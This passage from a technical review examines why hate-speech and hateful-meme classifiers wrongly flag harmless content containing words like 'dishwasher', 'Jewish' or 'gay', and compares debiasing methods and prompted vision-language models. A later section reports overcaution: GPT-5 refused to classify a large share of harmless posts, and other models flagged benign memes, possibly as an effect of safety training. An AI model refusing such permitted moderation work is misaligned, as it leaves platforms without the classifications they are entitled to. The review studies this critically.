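- Put the placeholder in every new meme that contains the word. All of them then carry a sign that the classifier has seen only in misogynous memes, which would cause more false positives.
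- Mask the test memes by their true labels. This gives away the answers and would be impossible on a platform.

The 2025 paper describes masking only for the training data, without specifying whether test memes were masked. The results suggest that Balducci and colleagues left them unmasked. If the placeholders had revealed the labels, the AUC on the hard set should have been close to 1. A small loss on ordinary memes would also be consistent with unmasked test memes if the classifiers had learned to treat "dishwasher" as harmless, since nearly all ordinary MAMI memes with the word are misogynous.

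The reversed link is probably weak in practice because the text classifiers receive one list of numbers for the whole caption, and changing one word shifts that list only a little. A model that processes the caption word by word, such as VisualBERT, could learn the reversed link more easily.

Using the same placeholder in every meme, whatever its label, would avoid the problem. Ramponi and Tonelli did this with identity terms in text, which cut false positives but also removed some useful information.

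### Which shortcuts each remedy reaches

The remedies differ in which features they can correct and in what they add to the data that a model could misuse.

| Remedy | What it can correct | What it leaves | New pattern it can create |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced article passages | Listed words in text | Unlisted words, and words that inherit a high score from similar ones | The word is safe in encyclopedic prose |
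| Benign confounders | Any word or picture that annotators reused in a harmless copy | Words in captions that are hateful over any picture | The meme that shares both halves with others is hateful |
| Generated neutral memes | Group names and pictures in memes with hateful captions | Shortcuts from memes with hateful pictures | Machine-made style is harmless |
| Masking by class | Listed words and objects | Unlisted words and objects | The placeholder is misogynous and the exposed word is harmless |
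| REPAIR | In principle, any feature that makes examples too easy | Features that remain common in the half it keeps | None by design, but mislabeled memes gain influence |

Correcting the data with a list of suspect terms takes little work and is precise if the list is good. Dixon's hand-written list has identity terms but no violence words. The score $S(e)$ can be used to find words like "chloroform" that nobody would think to list, but only if they are already common enough in the dataset to measure. Benign confounders take the most work of any remedy, but they don't require a list. This matters more for memes because the suspect feature may be a headscarf or a kitchen rather than a word.

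For an existing dataset, the improvement that takes the least work may be to write more harmless copies of hateful examples containing the most imbalanced words, until the harmless share for each word matches that of the whole dataset. This would combine Dixon's target with Kiela's method. It would work for "muslims" in Hateful Memes. For "rape" in MAMI, it would take roughly as many new harmless memes as there are misogynous ones with the word.

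None of the remedies works well against a shortcut that depends on a word and a picture together, such as "woman plus dishwasher". Replacing the woman or rewriting the caption produces a harmless meme without the combination, so adding these edited copies can strengthen the shortcut. Weakening it requires training on harmless memes that contain both, such as the joke about using a dishwasher wrongly that Rizzi and colleagues put in their test set.

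## Correcting the training objective or the output

Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, so researchers can discourage a shortcut by adding a term that penalizes it. They can also leave the trained model unchanged and correct its scores. Researchers first developed most of these methods for text.

In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues trained BERT on about 24,000 posts from Gab, of which 2,027 were hateful. They listed 25 group words, such as "muslim" and "black", that had high weights in a simple word-count classifier. They then ran the trained BERT model on 12,500 New York Times articles containing these words. They assumed the articles were harmless, but the model flagged 22% of them.

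Their correction penalizes the importance of the listed words:

$$L = L' + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

$L'$ is the ordinary loss, $S$ is the list, $x$ is the post and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance $\phi(w)$ is how much the hate score falls without word $w$. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the penalty is 0.4 if "muslim" raises the score by 2 and 0.025 if it raises the score by 0.5.

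A classifier that ignored group names would struggle to tell an attack on a group from an ordinary insult. Kennedy and colleagues therefore measured a group name's importance with Sampling and Occlusion (SOC), which replaces the neighboring words with alternatives from a language model and averages the results. "Muslim" can still have a large effect next to a rare insult, as long as its average effect among likely neighbors is small. They compared SOC with plain occlusion, which keeps the original neighbors, and with deleting the 25 words from both the training and test posts.

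| Method | News articles wrongly flagged | Hateful Gab posts caught | Harmless Gab posts wrongly flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no correction | 22% | 67% | 9% |
| Words deleted | 10% | 60% | 9% |
| Occlusion penalty, α = 0.1 | 11% | 70% | 14% |
| SOC penalty, α = 0.1 | 17% | 69% | 9% |
| SOC penalty, α = 1 | 10% | 69% | 12% |

(The last column follows from the published precision and recall and the 372 hateful and 1,214 harmless test posts.)

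Deleting the words halved the false positives on news but raised the share of hateful posts the classifier missed from 33% to 40%. The stronger SOC penalty reduced false positives on news equally well without raising that share, but it seems to have increased false positives on Gab itself. The weaker penalty avoided that increase but removed fewer than half as many false positives on news.

One possible reason is that the penalty moves weight to words outside the list. After the correction, "poisoned" and "infection" became more important, which makes sense because people use such words to dehumanize others. But "stayed", "alive" and "ought" also became more important, and these look like new shortcuts.

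The problem was smaller in a classifier trained on Stormfront posts. It flagged 7.7% of the news articles before the correction and 4.6% with the stronger penalty, and it caught 54% of hateful posts in both cases.

### Spreading attention without a word list

*Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* avoids choosing words in advance. The paper treats it as a warning sign if a word puts nearly all its self-attention weight on itself. It measures the spread of the weights by their entropy:

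$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the weight that word $i$ gives to word $j$. With four words, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17, and equal weights give 1.39. The method subtracts a multiple of the average entropy in every layer from the loss, so training favors words that draw on more context.

In one example, a harmless tweet from a survivor mentions rape and abuse. Plain BERT flagged it, and so did BERT with Kennedy's penalty, which relies on a list of group names that would not have covered "rape". BERT with the entropy term did not flag it.

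The paper also reports a test of Kennedy's penalty with an incomplete word list. On templates about women, the penalty raised the average BPSN AUC from 0.67 to 0.77 with the full list, but the average stayed at 0.67 when "woman" and "women" were left off. The entropy method, which uses no list, reached 0.75.

These averages don't show whether false positives fell. If every term fills the same sentences, averaging BPSN AUC over the terms compares the same pairs of sentences as averaging BNSP AUC, so the two averages must be equal. The F1 scores are more informative, because they allow a rough estimate of the error rates at the threshold the classifier used:

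| Templates | Model | Harmless sentences flagged | Hateful sentences caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misogyny, English | BERT | 56% | 75% |
| | With entropy term | 57% | 86% |
| Various groups, English | BERT | 26% | 31% |
| | With entropy term | 93% | 98% |

On the misogyny templates, the method found more hate but didn't reduce false positives. On real tweets from the same dataset, the same calculation suggests that false positives fell from 37% to 34%, while the share of misogyny caught stayed at about 77%.

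In the other dataset, 88% of the training tweets were hateful, and the corrected classifier labeled almost everything hateful. Its average BPSN AUC was still higher than plain BERT's (0.71 versus 0.67), so it ranked the sentences better. With a higher threshold, this better ranking could lead to fewer false positives, but the method doesn't set the threshold.

### Why deleting the word can fail

*Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It* (Panda, Kobren and colleagues, 2022) reports that BERT, trained on Dixon's Wikipedia comments, flagged nearly every harmless template sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual". Replacing the identity terms in the training comments with a blank marker didn't help. The average false positive rate across terms was 7.7% with the markers and 7.3% without.

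Panda and colleagues attribute this to other words acting as proxies. BERT is pre-trained to predict hidden words from their neighbors, so it already associates "gay" with words like "lesbian" and "homophobia" and with insults that often appear nearby. If it then learns from the Wikipedia comments that these neighbors are toxic, it can give "gay" a high score even though the word never appears in the labeled data. They didn't test this directly, though they cite an earlier finding that deletion reduces bias in a model that starts from random weights but not in a pre-trained one.

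Deletion probably worked for Kennedy and colleagues because they also removed the words from the posts they tested, so their classifier never scored a post containing "gay".

Panda and colleagues' own method, D-BIAS, hides the proxies as well. It finds them with a normalized version of pointwise mutual information:

$$nPMI(w; a) = \frac{\log \dfrac{p(w,a)}{p(w)\,p(a)}}{-\log p(w,a)}$$

The value is 1 if word $w$ and identity term $a$ always occur together, 0 if they are independent, and close to −1 if they almost never do. During training, D-BIAS replaces every word whose value is above a chosen threshold with the blank marker. Hiding 30% of all words at random did not help, so the choice of words matters.

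With D-BIAS, the false positive rate on the templates fell from nearly 100% to about 18% for "gay" and 30% for "homosexual". D-BIAS also missed about 16% of the toxic "gay" sentences, whereas plain BERT missed almost none because it flagged nearly everything. (The paper's text gives a false positive rate of 38% for "gay", but this is inconsistent with its other figures. Accuracy on the "gay" sentences was 83% and half of them are toxic, so the false positive rate and the miss rate must add up to 34%.)

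Real comments show a similar trade-off. For identity terms with at least ten test comments, the average false positive rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, but accuracy also fell, from 90.7% to 89.8%, so the classifier must have missed more toxic comments. If a fifth of the comments were toxic, the share it missed rose by about 12 percentage points. The masking probably caused this, because the proxies for "gay" include slurs, "sucks" and "die", and hiding them removes some of the clearest examples of abuse from the training data.

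### A causal diagram and nine datasets

*Mitigating Biases in Hate Speech Detection from A Causal Perspective* (Zhang, Chen and Yang, 2023) attributes the spurious correlations to two confounders, hidden causes that make two things vary together. One affects how often different groups appear in a language model's initial training text, and the other affects the contexts in which a labeled dataset mentions those groups. For example, posts from a white supremacist forum mostly mention people of color in hateful contexts.

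To counter the first confounder, the researchers trained one BERT model on nine hate speech datasets at once, with a separate output layer for each. To counter the second, they used GPT-3 to write harmless sentences containing identity words that correlate with hate. Models trained on the different datasets voted on whether each sentence really was harmless, and the researchers added those that passed to the training data.

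Joint training raised the average macro-F1 from 75.3 to 84.0, and adding the GPT-3 sentences raised it to 86.4. Deleting suspicious words after joint training gave 85.3. Much of the gain from joint training may come from using labels from nine datasets, which would help even if the causal diagram were wrong. Training BERT to predict hidden words in hateful posts, another method aimed at the same confounder, slightly lowered the average to 74.6.

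The method had a larger advantage on a separate challenge set, where it scored 88.5, against 82.5 for joint training alone and 79.0 with deletion. But GPT-3 wrote both the extra training sentences and the harmless half of that set, so the classifier may have learned to treat GPT-3's style as a sign that text is harmless. A meme classifier could learn the same about Gemini's drawings.

More direct evidence comes from four harmless forum posts that the original classifier had flagged, including "I wonder if one of these guys is a Jew." Hiding the identity words changed the original classifier's output by 0.76 on average, but the corrected classifier's by only 0.04. Zhang and colleagues don't report false positive rates or how much hate either classifier missed.

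They also looked for misleading phrases, such as "all the" or a hashtag before an insult. They measured each phrase's effect on a model trained on one dataset and subtracted its average effect on models trained on all nine. Most differences were below 0.2, which suggests that phrasing causes fewer errors than single words do. But this measure can't detect a bias that all the datasets share. If "Muslim" raised every model's score by 0.5, the difference would be zero.

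### General debiasing methods on hateful tweets

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested debiasing methods that had worked on other language tasks. They trained RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on tweets from Founta's dataset.

One method trains two classifiers together: a simple one that receives only counts of suspect words, and a main one that receives the whole tweet. The main classifier gains little from learning what the simple one already predicts, so it should rely more on other evidence. The simple classifier is discarded after training. Other methods keep only a third of the training tweets, such as those for which the model has the least confidence in the correct label.

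| Training | F1, all tweets | False positives, group names | False positives, swear words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.3 | 10.2% | 64.7% |
| Paired with swear-word classifier | 85.6 | 14.0% | 43.7% |
| Paired with classifier for all suspect words | 86.9 | 11.2% | 44.6% |
| Random third of tweets | 92.2 | 9.3% | 67.2% |
| Hardest third | 92.6 | 6.3% | 62.0% |
| Easiest third | 91.9 | 5.9% | 60.3% |

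Pairing helped with swear words but not with group names, and it made the classifier miss far more abuse. When Zhou and colleagues paired it with the swear-word classifier, the share of toxic tweets it missed rose from about 6% to 17%, assuming toxic tweets are as common in the test set as in the whole dataset.

Training on the hardest third reduced false positives on group names without lowering overall F1. This is the best result in the table, but the classifier still flagged nearly two thirds of the harmless tweets with swear words. Training on the easiest third gave a similar result for group names, even though those names correlate more strongly with toxicity in that subset than in the full data. The strength of the correlation in the training data therefore doesn't by itself determine how many false positives the classifier produces.

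This test set has too few harmless tweets containing slurs to judge any method. The published false positive rates, such as 85.7% and 71.4%, are consistent with a total of 14 such tweets, so the best improvement amounts to two tweets.

For African American English, the researchers also tried changing labels. They used GPT-3 to rewrite toxic-labeled tweets in white-aligned English, and if a classifier labeled the new version harmless, they relabeled the original tweet as harmless. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changes and agreed with 84% of them on average.

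After retraining on relabeled tweets, the classifier wrongly flagged 12.7% of harmless tweets in the dialect, down from 16.8%. Training on the hardest third of the data lowered the rate to 13.7%. But on tweets from users who had stated their race, only relabeling clearly narrowed the gap in how often the classifier flagged Black and white users. Relabeling reduced the gap from 5.4 to 3.7 percentage points, while training on the hardest third reduced it to 5.3.

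Relabeling lowered F1 from 92.3 to 91.6, but the test labels probably contain the same dialect bias as the training labels, so some of the apparent misses could be correct decisions about harmless tweets. Zhou and colleagues advise against using GPT-3 translations in practice and recommend annotators who speak the dialect.

### A meme classifier with more context

Kumari and colleagues tried to reduce bias in meme classifiers by giving the model more context. Their CTXSGMNet adds three components to VisualBERT:

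- A memory network takes CLIP's representation of the caption and processes the words in order, both forwards and backwards. Attention then combines the result with VisualBERT's representation of the meme.
- A scene graph describes the picture as relationships between objects, such as "woman holding pan". The model keeps 20 of these and gives more weight to those closest to the caption.
- A contrastive loss trains the model to give similar representations to the same meme when it uses the memory network and when it uses the scene graph, and different ones to different memes.

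The contrastive loss for meme $i$ is

$$L_{con} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(C_i, C'_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \ne i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(C_i, C'_k)/\tau)}$$

where $C_i$ is the representation with the memory network, $C'_i$ is the one with the scene graph, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures their similarity, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes between memes. Kumari and colleagues say this loss brings memes of the same class together, but the formula doesn't use the labels. Nor does any part of the training objective mention suspect words, so any reduction in bias has to come indirectly from better use of context.

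The table gives results on MAMI. The last two columns are the sums of differences in error rates between suspect words, so lower is better.

| Model | Macro-F1 | False positive disparity | False negative disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.9 | 17.6 | 7.5 |
| VisualBERT baseline | 71.4 | 11.8 | 7.9 |
| PromptHate | 80.0 | 10.6 | 4.8 |
| CTXSGMNet, memory only | 77.0 | 11.6 | 5.9 |
| CTXSGMNet, scene graph only | 77.0 | 9.6 | 4.9 |
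| CTXSGMNet, no contrastive loss | 73.8 | 12.1 | 6.2 |
| CTXSGMNet, full | 79.6 | 7.0 | 3.6 |

CTXSGMNet has a higher F1 and smaller disparities than its baseline. Some of the reduction in disparity may come from better classification overall, because when a model makes fewer mistakes, its error rates can differ less between words. But a higher F1 does not always come with a much smaller disparity. The memory network alone raised F1 by more than five points but barely changed the false positive disparity.

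PromptHate is a more useful comparison because its F1 on MAMI is almost the same as CTXSGMNet's, but its false positive disparity is about 50% higher. Accuracy alone therefore probably doesn't explain CTXSGMNet's lower disparity. CTXSGMNet also has smaller advantages on Hateful Memes and a dataset of harmful COVID-19 memes.

Memotion2 is the exception. CTXSGMNet raises F1 there from the baseline's 51.1 to 56.7, but both disparities are also larger. The extra context can therefore raise a classifier's F1 without making its errors more even.

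It is hard to tell which component produces the improvement. In the published equations, the final prediction uses only the representation with the memory network, and the scene graph affects training only through the contrastive loss. Without that loss, the model should therefore match the memory-only version, yet their F1 scores differ by more than three points. Either the equations leave something out, or results vary that much between training runs. Kumari and colleagues report using one default random seed, so their results can't show which explanation is right.

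The disparities also measure only how unevenly the model wrongly flags harmless memes, not how often it does so. F1 rose, so the model probably didn't miss more hate overall, but the researchers describe some misogynous memes that it labeled harmless because it had become too cautious. Repeating the test that replaced "dishwasher" with "pot", this time with CTXSGMNet and in both jokes and attacks, would show whether the new model depends less on "dishwasher".

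### Scaling down the score

Balducci and colleagues correct a classifier's output without retraining it. Their ensemble adds up the probabilities from several simple classifiers, giving more weight to those with a higher F1. If a meme contains an element associated with misogyny, such as "dishwasher", the method multiplies the misogynous total by a factor $m$ below 1:

$$P(c^+) = m \sum_{g} P(c^+ \mid g)\,F_1^+(g)$$

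Here $g$ is one of the classifiers, $c^+$ is the misogynous label and $F_1^+(g)$ is the classifier's F1 for that label. The non-misogynous total stays the same. For elements associated with harmless memes, such as "ambulance", the method scales down the non-misogynous total instead. The scaling factor is the bias measure MBE for memes with such elements, so the correction is stronger when the score is worse. A second version uses a separate factor for each element.

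The paper doesn't report the value of $m$, but a reasonable guess is 0.79, the ensemble's overall MBE. The table applies this value to three invented memes containing "dishwasher", with totals that add up to 1 before the correction.

| Meme | Misogynous total before | Misogynous total after | Non-misogynous total | New label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless joke | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 | Harmless |
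| Subtle attack | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.45 | Harmless |
| Blatant attack | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.30 | Misogynous |

With the correction, the classifier no longer flags the joke, but it misses the subtle attack. The correction in effect raises the threshold for memes with a suspect element, since the classifier now assigns the misogynous label only if that label's original total is above $1/(1+m)$, or 0.56. A single factor can't change how memes that contain the word rank against each other, so the classifier gets no better at telling a dishwasher joke from a dishwasher attack.

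The value of this trade-off depends on how often people use the word in attacks. Suppose 100 memes contain "dishwasher", and a tenth of the jokes and a tenth of the attacks score between 0.50 and 0.56. If 90 of the memes are attacks, the correction removes one false positive but misses nine attacks. If only ten are attacks, it removes nine false positives and misses one attack. In MAMI, most memes containing the word are misogynous, but this may not be true on a platform.

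The published AUCs are as follows.

| Input | Correction | Ordinary test | Hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and image | None | 0.779 | 0.799 |
| | One factor | 0.773 | 0.815 |
| | Factor for each element | 0.772 | 0.810 |
| Text only | None | 0.731 | 0.761 |
| | One factor | 0.731 | 0.770 |
| | Factor for each element | 0.731 | 0.774 |
| Image only | None | 0.688 | 0.609 |
| | One factor | 0.688 | 0.597 |
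| | Factor for each element | 0.688 | 0.593 |

With text and images together, scaling improved the hard-set AUC nearly as much as masking did (0.819) and reduced performance on ordinary memes less. But the gain is small for such a small test set. The average also combines two opposite effects, because lowering the score of every meme with "dishwasher" makes the harmless ones more likely to be classified correctly and the misogynous ones less likely. Balducci and colleagues don't report these effects separately.

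The correction worsened results on the hard set when the model used only images. Tags like "woman" are only weakly associated with misogyny, so there may have been little bias to remove, but the correction still lowered the scores of misogynous memes showing women.

MBE is also a questionable correction factor because it measures how well the ensemble ranks memes, not whether it scores them too high. If the ensemble missed many attacks containing "dishwasher", its MBE for that word would be low, and the correction would reduce those attacks' scores further.

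### Newer methods for multimodal models

Other corrections are meant to remove only the misleading part of a prediction. *Beyond Spurious Signals* (2025) does this for multimodal language models that detect sarcasm. In one case, a post with quoted phrases such as "too much" got a 53% probability of sarcasm, although its correct label was "not sarcastic". The paper attributes the error to the quoted phrases, which often accompany sarcasm online, and corrects the prediction by discounting their influence.

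The same idea could reduce the effect of "Islamic" on a meme's hate score, but it could also discount the word in real attacks. The sarcasm example comes from the training set, so it is weak evidence about new posts.

Bhaskar and colleagues instead use steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that shift a model's internal representations. They train one for each layer of a vision-language model and leave the model's weights unchanged. Their benchmark has ten versions of each meme, which makes it well suited to testing such a correction. A steering vector could reduce false positives just by making the model less likely to label anything hateful, so a fair test would count both the hateful versions the model misses and the harmless ones it flags.

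## Keyword errors in prompted vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in words. Companies train these models for general use, so a developer can turn one into a meme classifier by writing a prompt, without changing the model's weights. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, while a few-shot prompt adds a few memes with their correct answers.

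VisualBERT probably learned to react to "Islamic" during fine-tuning on labeled memes. A prompted model skips that step, so any oversensitivity must have another source. It could come from pretraining on web text, where people also name groups to attack them, or from safety training, in which developers teach a model to refuse or criticize offensive material. Prompting the model to look for hate may also contribute.

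### A harmless meme with the word "Jewish"

Chowdhury, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy* (not Dhara and Sheth's paper with the same main title), tested four models on 500 memes from Hateful Memes, half of them hateful. They asked each model for a label and a short justification, using a zero-shot prompt and a few-shot prompt with three examples.

Two of the models, LLaVA-7B and Claude 3 Haiku, flagged a harmless meme containing the word "Jewish". In their explanations, LLaVA-7B called the text a derogatory statement about someone's religion, and Claude 3 Haiku wrote that the meme used stereotypical and offensive language. The meme contained no such language. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that "Jewish" triggered both errors and suggest that safety training made the models too sensitive to it. But they didn't test the safety-training explanation or check whether replacing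 the word changed the label.

The table gives each model's error rates on all 500 memes, which follow from the published recall for each class.

| Model | Prompt | Hateful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | Zero-shot | 62% | 34% |
| | Few-shot | 61% | 41% (or 27%) |
| Qwen2-7B | Zero-shot | 66% | 14% |
| | Few-shot | 68% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Zero-shot | 63% | 49% (or 26%) |
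| | Few-shot | 54% | 33% |
| GPT-4o mini | Zero-shot | 49% | 23% |
| | Few-shot | 43% | 26% |

Two rows contain figures that can't all be right. For those rows, the number in parentheses is the rate implied by the precision and recall for hateful memes. Because of this inconsistency, it is unclear whether the examples made Claude 3 Haiku flag more or fewer harmless memes.

These rates cover every harmless meme in the sample, and Chowdhury and colleagues don't report a separate rate for those that name a group. The "Jewish" meme shows that the error can happen, but not how often. All four models also date from 2023 or 2024.

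### Newer models and posts that look hateful

Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Sum of Its Parts*, tested newer models on H-VLI, a dataset of posts that each pair an image with a short text. The text, the image and the combination have separate labels, so researchers can pick out harmless posts in which one part would be hateful by itself. In one example, the text complains about "one big, ugly dyke holding everything back", and the picture presumably shows a flood barrier. In another, someone shares a transphobic meme to condemn it, but GPT-4o labeled the post hateful.

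The test set has about 290 such posts. The table shows how many of them the models flagged when asked for a yes-or-no decision, first with a single zero-shot prompt and then after a staged debate.

| Model | Single prompt | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini | 68% | 27% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 53% | 32% |

With the single prompt, GPT-4o did much better on harmless posts in which neither part looked hateful. The posts that Sun and colleagues classify as easy include about 360 of these, and GPT-4o made about 38 mistakes across all the easy posts. Even if every mistake was a false positive, it flagged only about 11% of the 360 harmless posts. False positives were therefore at least five times as likely when a part looked hateful.

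This is a harder test than the "Jewish" meme, because many of the posts contain real slurs or hateful pictures. A model that flags them has failed to account for the context, but not necessarily because of a harmless group name. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, so the rates may now be lower.

Many of the posts are synthetic. Sun and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus write captions that would reverse the meaning of an image, and kept those that most annotators interpreted as intended. This probably removed many ambiguous cases, so disputed labels can't explain much of the models' error. But the captions may have a recognizable style. BERT, which receives only the text, flagged just 15% of these posts after training on other H-VLI examples. It couldn't have used the relationship between text and image, so it may have learned to recognize the style of machine-written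 rebuttals.

### Pretraining, safety training or the prompt?

The evidence is strongest for the prompt. In the debate, the same model plays both a prosecutor, who looks for signs of hate, and a defender, who looks for innocent explanations. The model under test then acts as the judge. If the prosecutor finds nothing, the debate ends. If it finds an explicit slur or symbol, the defender gets one reply. Otherwise, the two sides argue for up to three rounds.

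Qwen3-VL-Plus was the prosecutor and defender in every debate, so the other models in the table had help from a second model. When it was also the judge, all three roles used the same weights, but the debate still cut its false positives from 53% to 32%. The instructions and extra steps must therefore explain the drop.

However, the same method increased false positives on Hateful Memes. The published accuracy and recall on the development set imply the following rates, assuming half of the memes are hateful.

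| Model | Method | Hateful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Single prompt | 22% | 30% |
| | Debate | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-5-mini | Single prompt | 42% | 12% |
| | Debate | 17% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | Single prompt | 45% | 15% |
| | Debate | 17% | 36% |

For GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-VL-Plus, the debate detected far more hate but more than doubled the false positives. One possible reason is that the instructions tell the prosecutor to be "maximalist, hyper-vigilant, and strict" and the judge to find hate if any cue remains credible. In H-VLI, the defender can often point to a sentence that clearly condemns the hateful part. A harmless joke about a group may contain no such sentence.

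Some evidence also points to safety training, but it concerns refusals. GPT-5 refused to classify 22% of the H-VLI posts. The table shows its refusals on harmless posts when it had to choose either a category of hate or "not hate".

| Harmless posts | Total (approximate) | Refused by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part looks hateful | 361 | 1 |
| Only the image looks hateful | 169 | 18 |
| Only the text looks hateful | 119 | 46 |
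| Both parts look hateful | 66 | 44 |

GPT-5 refused 39% of the posts with hateful-looking text and a harmless image, compared with 11% of those in which only the image looked hateful. This suggests that words trigger refusals more easily than pictures. The debate reduced total refusals from 261 to 77, possibly because the judge had to weigh arguments about the post as well as the post itself.

Sun and colleagues left refusals out of the error rates, but a platform can't treat a harmless post as cleared if the model refuses to classify it. If GPT-5 refused about as many posts in the yes-or-no task, it cleared only about 40% of the harmless posts in which one part looked hateful.

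Safety training may not explain every refusal, because a company can also run a separate filter that blocks requests before the model answers. Even where safety training does cause refusals, it may not cause false positives. GPT-4o refused none of the posts but still flagged 61% of the harmless ones in the first table. A direct test would compare the same model before and after safety training on harmless memes that name groups, but none of these studies did this.

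The evidence that pretraining contributes to keyword errors comes from text, where Panda and colleagues blamed it for BERT's persistent errors on "gay". A vision-language model could have learned similar associations, but the meme studies don't isolate their effect.

### When the models miss hate

*Unpacking Hateful Memes* states that language models tend to interpret hateful memes as harmless. It cites earlier work for this claim and doesn't test it separately, but fine-tunes its own language model partly to counteract the tendency.

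Chowdhury and colleagues' results support the claim. In all eight runs, the models' miss rate on hateful memes was higher than their false-alarm rate on harmless ones. The researchers' zero-shot prompt may have contributed, because it included a sample answer with the label "non-hateful". With Sun and colleagues' single prompt, GPT-5-mini also had a higher miss rate, but GPT-4o had a higher false-alarm rate.

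A model can make both kinds of error by relying too much on the literal words. The word "Jewish" may raise the score of a harmless meme, while an insult made of ordinary words may not raise it. Qwen2-7B and Claude 3 Haiku both accepted a meme that puts the caption "family trip in Mexico" on a picture of a distressed immigrant family. Claude's justification described a family trip and didn't mention the distress.

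Classifiers fine-tuned on MAMI can give too much weight to the word "dishwasher", but GPT-4o classified a hateful meme about putting too much soap in "the dishwasher" as harmless because it took the word to mean the kitchen appliance. The debate didn't correct this error, since the prosecutor found nothing suspicious and the debate ended before the defender had to reply.

The same meme appears in *ExPO-HM* (Mei, Sun and colleagues, 2025), where a model trained on Hateful Memes also called it a lighthearted joke about a household problem. Learning the coded meaning would correct that mistake, but a model that learned only that "dishwasher" is an insult would start flagging jokes about actual dishwashers.

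### Training a model to explain before it decides

ExPO-HM trains a model to write an explanation first and then a label. Mei and colleagues wanted the model to identify who a meme attacks and how, as human moderators do, before deciding whether it is hateful. They trained Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, in three steps:

1. The model reads a policy manual listing the possible targets or types of attack, and learns to choose the right ones for each meme.
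2. It practices writing explanations followed by these detailed labels.
3. It continues with a mixture of detailed labels and simple hateful-or-harmless decisions.

The second and third steps use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different answers and receives a numerical reward for each. For every meme, it writes a group of explanations and answers. The training method, called GRPO, makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the group's average:

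$$A_g = \frac{r_g - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_g$ is the reward for answer $g$, and $A_g$ determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it. If the reward depended only on getting a yes-or-no label right, many groups would have identical rewards and teach the model nothing. Mei and colleagues therefore add a reward based on how certain the model is after writing its explanation:

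$$H(d \mid e, x) = -\sum_d \pi(d \mid e,x)\log \pi(d \mid e,x)$$

where $x$ is the meme and prompt, $e$ is the explanation, $d$ is a possible decision and $\pi$ is the probability the model gives it. This entropy is close to zero if the model is nearly certain. A correct answer earns the full bonus if the model is at least 98.7% certain, while an equally certain wrong answer receives a penalty. A wrong answer loses the larger reward for accuracy either way, but it can still earn the bonus if the model is unsure.

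Having the model explain before labelling did not help by itself. With ordinary GRPO, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL reached a macro-F1 of 74.5 on Hateful Memes, slightly below the 75.0 of a version trained to give only the label. ExPO-HM scored 81.1 on Hateful Memes and 82.3 on MAMI, where ordinary GRPO scored 76.8. The policy manual, the order of training and the certainty reward each improved the result on Hateful Memes.

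ExPO-HM also flagged the dishwasher meme, and its explanation was that the word reduces a person to a machine. This interpretation is reasonable, but the reward depends only on the format, the label and the model's certainty, not on whether the explanation is true. On a hateful meme, an explanation that treated "Muslims" as a derogatory term would get the same reward as one that described the actual attack.

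The model trained with the certainty reward was also very certain when it was wrong. Its average entropy was 0.019 for correct answers and 0.048 for wrong ones, and 0.048 corresponds to a certainty of about 99%. Raising the threshold would therefore probably remove few false positives. Overall, the model's confidence still matched its accuracy better than it did for the model trained with ordinary GRPO.

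Mei and colleagues don't report false positives for memes containing identity terms. On the task of naming the type of attack, the F1 for harmless memes rose from 79.6 with ordinary GRPO to 84.6 with ExPO-HM, which suggests that the model didn't gain its overall accuracy by flagging everything. But all the examples of corrected and remaining errors are hateful memes that a model missed, so they can't show whether ExPO-HM would also flag a harmless dishwasher joke.

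### Learning the background, then answering directly

In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that training a model to explain and classify at the same time makes it worse at classifying. Their method, ProKDA, separates the two tasks.

First, GPT-4o receives a training meme with its correct label and the group it attacks, if any. It writes one or two Wikipedia queries, then uses the results to explain the text, the picture and how they work together. Qwen2.5-VL learns to produce these explanations and labels. In the next stage, it learns to answer only "yes" or "no". In the final stage, it learns to prefer the correct answer on training memes it classified with low confidence. For the 7-billion-parameter version, these are memes for which the more likely label had a probability below 60%.

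ProKDA reached 83.5% accuracy on Hateful Memes, compared with 75.6% for training on labels alone and 72.0% for training the model to explain first. Without the background explanations, the other two stages reached 80.4%, so the explanations account for part of the gain.

Xu and colleagues don't report false positive rates, but they can be estimated from the accuracy and the two published F1 averages. The estimates below assume a test set of 510 harmless and 490 hateful memes, as Sun and colleagues report.

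| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Hateful memes missed | Harmless memes flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (zero-shot) | 64% | 10% |
| Explains, then answers | 46% | 11% |
| Answers directly | 37% | 13% |
| ProKDA | 22% | 11% |

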